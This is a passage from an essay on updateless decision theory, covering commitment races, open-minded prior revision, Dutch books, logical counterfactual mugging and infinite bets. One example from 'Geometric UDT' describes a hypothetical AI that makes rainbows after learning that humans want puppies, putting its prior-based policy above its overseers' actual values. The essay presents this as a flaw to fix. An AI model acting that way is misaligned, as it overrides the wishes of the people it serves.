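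Requiring an agent to avoid plans that are worse on every prior can also rule out more than it first seems to. In an example from the same discussion, with figures added here, a donor has no idea whether a project does good or harm. Depending on the prior, each dollar she gives does between −1 and +1 units of good on average. She is about to read a report that is equally likely to raise this value by 0.1 or lower it by 0.1. On every prior in the range, giving $2,000 after good news and nothing after bad news does 100 units more expected good than giving $1,000 regardless, so the requirement rules out the second plan. She still can't say whether either plan is better than giving nothing, and the example works only if reading the report has no side effects that she is equally unsure about.

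Another commenter defended the appeal to winning in Newcomb's problem by pointing out that a choice can affect whether you ever face it. If the predictor in transparent Newcomb never makes a mistake, someone who would take both boxes never sees the second one full, so on this account, getting $1,001,000 is not a real possibility for her. This defense doesn't work for an ordinary predictor, who is sometimes wrong, because an agent who sees the second box full can then take both and get $1,001,000.

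## What the updateless escape depends on

An updateless agent avoids sure losses because she never picks a dominated policy. The proof assumes that she has a single prior, keeps it for good, and faces a finite number of bets. But a real agent forms her first opinions when she knows very little, and it isn't obvious that she should base all her later choices on them.

### Committing on an early prior

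Martín Soto, who has worked on updateless theories with Abram Demski, raised this objection in 2024 using the game of Chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Suppose a driver loses 1 if she swerves and the other doesn't, 10 if they crash, and nothing if the other swerves.

Alice thinks the other driver can predict her policy. If her policy is to watch him and swerve if he keeps going, he will keep going and she will lose 1. If her policy is to keep going whatever she sees, he will swerve, unless he is reckless and never swerves. She assigns that a prior probability of 5 percent, so her expected loss from keeping going is 0.5, and she commits to that policy.

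Now suppose the other driver is an updateless agent with the same prior. They both keep going and each loses 10. They can see each other coming, but each has a policy of ignoring what the other does. If they had thought longer first, they might have realized they were reasoning alike. But thinking longer looks risky by Alice's prior, because a driver who discovers that the other has already committed has to swerve. Soto and others call this a commitment race.

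Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the comments that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information. She responds to what she learns as her earlier self would have wanted, so learning it can't harm her unless somebody punishes her just for knowing it. Soto agreed that she can learn whatever she likes. But her prior determines in advance which information may change her acts, and that selection can be bad. She can't fix this by learning everything first and then choosing what to use, because her choice would depend on everything she had learned, and the other driver could exploit that.

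Yudkowsky is right that information never makes an updateless agent worse off as judged by her own prior. This guarantee doesn't help her if the prior is wrong, though a wrong prior doesn't expose her to a sure loss. Alice's policy isn't dominated, because it does better than swerving against anyone who gives way to her. She can therefore keep crashing into other updateless drivers without being vulnerable to a Dutch book.

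### Revising the prior

Suppose it has never occurred to Alice that a driver might be reckless. When she thinks of it, she can't conditionalize on it, because her prior doesn't cover it. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) describe two ways she could respond in *Open-minded updatelessness*. If she is closed-minded, she carries on with her old policy. If she is open-minded, she asks what prior she should have had if she had thought of reckless drivers at the start. She then follows the policy that is best by this revised prior, among those consistent with what she has already done.

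If the revised prior gives reckless drivers a probability of p, never swerving has an expected loss of 10p, while swerving for anyone who keeps going loses 1. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves if p is above one tenth. An ordinary driver who knows this can keep going to make her worry about reckless drivers and swerve. She then loses 1, while a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always be best by the revised prior and also always prevent this kind of exploitation. They prefer the rule that is best by the revised prior, and think that refusing to revise whenever someone might exploit the revision gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation.

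An open-minded agent can suffer a sure loss from bets. Suppose a collector thinks a drawing is by either an old master or a modern forger, and gives each a credence of one half. On Monday a bookmaker sells her a $1 bet on the master for 50 cents. On Tuesday he asks whether one of the master's pupils might have drawn it. She had never considered this, and decides she should have given each of the three a credence of one third from the start. He then offers her 34 cents for the bet. This is more than she now thinks the bet is worth, so she sells it and loses 16 cents, whoever made the drawing.

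| Policy still open on Tuesday | Master | Pupil | Forger | Value by the revised prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the bet | +$0.50 | −$0.50 | −$0.50 | −$0.17 |
| Sell it for $0.34 | −$0.16 | −$0.16 | −$0.16 | −$0.16 |

She sells and loses 16 cents, no matter who made the drawing. Refusing both trades would have been better in every state, but by Tuesday she can no longer do that. A closed-minded collector would still value the bet at 50 cents and keep it.

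If she expects to revise, the bookmaker can exploit her without thinking of anything she hasn't. This answers the possible objection that he cheated because he had thought of the pupil and she hadn't. Suppose that on Monday she has credence 0.3 that a new suspect will occur to her by Tuesday, and doesn't regard this as evidence about the drawing. She also knows that if one does, her credence in the master will fall to one third. Lewis's bets then work against her as they did against the art dealer, with "a new suspect occurs to her" as E, and she loses (1/2 − 1/3) × 0.3, or 5 cents.

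She could protect herself by keeping some credence in reserve for people she hasn't thought of. If her price for the master on Monday were 45 cents, it would equal the average of the prices she expects to have on Tuesday. But to do this she has to guess how likely she is to think of something new and how much it will matter, and those guesses are part of the prior she was worried about.

### Possibilities that never go away

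Agents may also need to revise when nothing new has occurred to them. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, imagines Omega returning every week to ask for another $100, always based on the same coin toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week. An updateless agent pays every time, because the calculation is the same each week. Demski suspects that many people who would happily pay at first would feel like fools by the hundredth week.

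Demski describes a case in which an updateless agent's prior stops her from paying Omega even once. Suppose her prior gives some probability to living in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy on Earth is to refuse Omega. If that probability is one in a thousand, a reward of $5 million is enough to make her refuse. She refuses even after living on Earth for decades, because she still judges policies by her prior. An agent needs a broad prior to be able to learn about many kinds of world, and a broad prior is likely to include many worlds like Lizard World.

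Demski considers a rule, without fully endorsing it, under which the agent eventually updates on every fact. The agent would pay Omega for a while and then stop. This way of replacing a prior is safe from Lewis's bets. An updateless agent and a conditionalizer price ordinary bets the same way, so a bookmaker gains nothing when the agent changes from one to the other. The agent does give up some expected gains from people who predict her behavior.

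An imaginary critic in Demski's post objects that such an agent would want to rewrite herself as an updateless one. Demski answers that an agent with a poor prior might want to rewrite herself anyway, and that nobody had proved that updateless agents wouldn't. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have since proved that they wouldn't in *Understanding Trust* (2025), for an agent who compares whole policies and whose outward behaviour is all that affects what she gets. They find the result unsatisfying because she settles everything in a single calculation too large for any real agent. Their proof for an agent who chooses one act at a time needs much stronger assumptions, such as that she can tell how good her best future act will be before she knows which act it is.

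Another proposal adjusts the prior once, at the start. In *Geometric UDT* (Demski 2025), the designers of a powerful AI know that humans value either puppies or rainbows, and think each equally likely. The AI will find out which within seconds. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Humans also care just as much about what the AI would have done had their values been different, so if they value rainbows, a policy of making rainbows in both cases is worth 200 to them. That policy has an expected value of half of 200, or 100, while making whichever one humans value has an expected value of half of 90 plus half of 100, or 95. An updateless AI therefore makes rainbows even after learning that humans want puppies.

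Demski's remedy is to have the two hypotheses bargain. The AI guarantees each at least what it would get from an updateful AI, then maximizes the product of their gains above that level. Here neither can gain without the other losing, so the AI makes whatever humans turn out to value. It acts as if its prior for puppies had been 10/19 instead of one half, and because it keeps to that prior, it is as safe from bookmakers as before. The method fails if the values under one hypothesis are the exact opposite of those under another, because no policy can then benefit both. One commenter thought the AI should simply make rainbows, since they are easier to make and the humans in the example don't mind which world they are in. Demski replied that humans have one set of true values, and that the bargain keeps the AI from ignoring it completely.

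### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Omega can run counterfactual mugging with the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, treating odd as tails and even as heads. Suppose Omega asks you for $100 because the digit is odd. You have never calculated the digit, and would have given odd and even a credence of one half each. By that prior, the expected value of paying is again $4,950.

But if the digit is odd, it could not have been even. In every logically possible state, someone who pays loses $100 and someone who refuses loses nothing, so paying is a dominated policy. The updateless agent doesn't recognize this because her prior gives half its weight to an impossible state. If the probability axioms require a credence of 1 in every mathematical truth, her prior violates them. Anyone who charges her 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is even is certain to gain 50 cents, although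 he can't know that unless he has done the calculation. Demski and colleagues point out that Dutch book arguments usually assume a bookmaker who knows all the logical consequences of his beliefs, and no real agent can protect herself from such a bookmaker.

Some people in the forum debates doubted that Omega's offer makes sense, since anything follows from a false mathematical claim. Others answered that Omega only has to forecast what you would do if you heard the claim, which may be much easier than proving the claim false.

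It is harder to say which standpoint the agent should plan from when Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. For a coin, she can use her opinions from before the toss, but for a digit she needs a time when she didn't know it and could already work out that paying was worth $4,950. Such a time is easy to find for the trillionth digit. If Omega picks the first digit, though, she may never have been able to do the calculation without knowing that pi begins with a 3. An agent who reasons step by step can't compare policies before she knows any mathematics, because the comparison itself requires some.

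If she goes back as far as she can, she reaches opinions she had barely thought about. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and others published in 2016. It sets prices for bets on mathematical claims and improves them as it computes for longer, so that bettors with limited computing power can't easily exploit them. Its earliest prices can be almost anything, so a policy that looks best by those prices is close to arbitrary. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, a 2025 forum post, argues that an updateless agent could follow a stupid strategy forever because she was once wrong about mathematics. The post adds that updateless theorists disagree about how far back to go on ordinary facts. Some would go back to before the agent existed, in case someone forecast her conduct when deciding whether to create her.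 She would then know only what pure reason could tell her about the universe.

One participant in the forum debates would have the agent update on her calculations but not on observations, such as how a coin lands. Once she had calculated the digit of pi, she would refuse Omega's offer about it, and she would lose nothing in any possible world by refusing. Soto objected that the distinction between observation and calculation isn't sharp, and that the agent might do badly when bargaining with agents who don't make it. The participant accepted that disadvantage.

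Demski and colleagues look instead for a mathematical prior that does little harm even if it is poor. They use a version of counterfactual mugging with evidence. Omega's coin may be biased, with every degree of bias equally likely beforehand, and you watch some practice tosses. Omega then tosses the coin for real. It asks you for $10 if the coin lands tails, and pays you $100 on heads if you would have paid on tails. If there are ten practice tosses and all land tails, the probability of tails on the next toss is 11/12.

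If Omega considers only what you would have done after those ten practice tosses, you should refuse, because paying is worthwhile only if the probability of tails is at most 10/11. If Omega instead averages over everything you might have seen in practice, you should pay, just as you would with a fair coin. An updateless agent thus uses the evidence exactly as much as Omega does in its forecast. Demski and colleagues want her to treat calculations the same way, acting as if she had updated on them unless she has a good reason not to.

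Nobody yet knows how to build such a prior. An updateless agent needs a list of possible observations, and it is unclear what counts as an observation when she has only been thinking. Demski and colleagues suggest using her complete set of beliefs at each moment. However, a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many claims at any time, and a claim that lists all those prices is longer than any of those claims, so it has no price itself. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for these long claims, which would let the agent treat each change in her prices as ordinary conditionalization. She would still need sensible opinions about what would follow from each of her possible policies, and Demski and colleagues offer only conjectures about that.

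### Infinitely many bets

With infinitely many offers, an agent can face a sure loss even if her prior is perfect. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2004) illustrates this with the Satan's Apple problem. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She wants as much apple as possible, but she cares far more about staying in the Garden of Eden, and God will expel her if she takes infinitely many pieces. Satan tells her to consider the pieces one at a time. Whatever she does about the others, taking one more piece gives her more apple and can't turn a finite number of pieces into infinitely many. So she takes every piece, and God expels her.

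Choosing a policy lets Eve see that "take everything" is worse than "take nothing", but it doesn't tell her what to do instead. If the first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter and so on, taking the first ten gets her all but about a thousandth of it, and taking the first eleven gets her more still. Every policy is worse than some other, so none is best. Eve has to settle for a policy that is good enough, which the updateless theories described so far don't allow for.

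A bookmaker can do the same with money. *Trust in Bayes*, a forum post, summarizes an argument by Vann McGee that anyone whose utility has no upper limit is open to a Dutch book. An agent who values every dollar equally is such a person. Suppose that someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and before the first toss the bookmaker offers her an endless series of bets. The first four are these:

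| | First tails on toss 1 | On toss 2 | On toss 3 | On toss 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −$1 | +$3 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet 2 | $0 | −$4 | +$9 | $0 |
| Bet 3 | $0 | $0 | −$10 | +$21 |
| Bet 4 | $0 | $0 | $0 | −$22 |
| Total | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 |

Bet 1 has an expected gain of 25 cents, bet 2 of 12.5 cents, and each later bet of half as much as the one before. She wants every one of them, but if she takes them all, she loses $1 whichever toss is the first to land tails, and the coin has no chance of landing heads forever. An updateless agent sees that taking them all is worse than taking none. But taking the first n is worth 50 cents minus 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ dollars, which increases with n, so she has no best policy either.

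Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Dutch book arguments have no force in infinite cases, and that an agent may reasonably have utilities without an upper limit. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* similarly finds that people in these cases can be exploited even though nothing is obviously wrong with their preferences.

Real agents can meet this condition more easily than any of the others, since nobody lives long enough to accept infinitely many bets. Meeting it doesn't make the series attractive, however. If the bookmaker stops after twenty bets, an updateless agent who values every dollar equally takes them all. She then loses $1 unless the first twenty tosses all land heads, and the chance of that is about one in a million. This isn't a Dutch book, because she might win more than $3 million.

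### A single choice and expected utility

So far the updateless agent has ranked policies by their expected value. One of the main arguments for ranking gambles this way is that agents who don't can be led into a sure loss, but this argument relies on comparing several choices, such as the two swaps that cost Rhoda money. One participant in the forum debates argues that an updateless agent can't lose money this way, because she makes only one choice, of a policy. According to the participant, that choice has no others to be consistent with, so the agent has no reason to prefer the policy with the highest expected utility.

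This is correct about sure losses. Suppose Rhoda becomes updateless but still ranks policies by her own rule, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes. She will still pay 50 cents to swap the risky prize for the safe one, but she won't swap back, because making both swaps is worse in every state than keeping the risky prize, and her rule never ranks a dominated policy first. Comparing whole policies protects her from the bookmaker, and expected utility is only one way to compare them.

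This weakens the case for paying after a lost bet. By Rhoda's rule, a policy of paying the stranger is worth −$100 plus a quarter of $220, or −$45, so she would decline the bet. She would pay Omega, since that policy is worth $2,425 to her, but an updateless agent who looked only at the worst outcome would refuse. None of these agents can suffer a sure loss in these cases, so anyone who says that rationality requires paying because the policy is worth $4,950 needs an argument for expected value that doesn't rely on avoiding sure loss.

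*Geometric UDT* appeals to complete class theorems. Roughly, these show that a policy maximizes expected utility for some prior if no other policy is at least as good on every hypothesis and better on some. But nobody has to believe that prior. Taking the safe prize maximizes expected value only for someone who thinks ticket 1 is at least as likely to come up as tickets 2 to 11 put together, and Rhoda doesn't think that. The theorems imply that some prior fits the choice she made, but they don't determine which choice she should make.

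She may have better reasons. She may find the independence axiom plausible in itself as a condition on how to rank policies, including those she will never adopt. And if a policy covers thousands of small, independent bets, the total will almost certainly be close to its expected value, so even Rhoda would rank such policies nearly as an expected-value maximizer does. This second reason applies to much of ordinary betting, but not to a single request for $100 from someone you will never meet again.

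*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* criticizes consistency more broadly. The post considers consistency a good standard for beliefs partly because people with reasonable priors tend to agree once they have seen enough evidence. An updateless agent is fully consistent, but she may never benefit from that agreement because she keeps acting on her first prior.

The post's alternative is a theory known on the forum as Son of EDT, in which an agent starts out following EDT and uses everything she currently knows to choose a policy for the future. She should then handle versions of Newcomb's problem that she foresaw. But the post concedes that an agent who can rewrite herself might do so in the first moments of her existence, when she knows almost nothing, and would then be stuck with an early prior after all. If she waits until she has learned more, she follows ordinary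 EDT in the meantime, and a bookmaker can use the termite letter against her.
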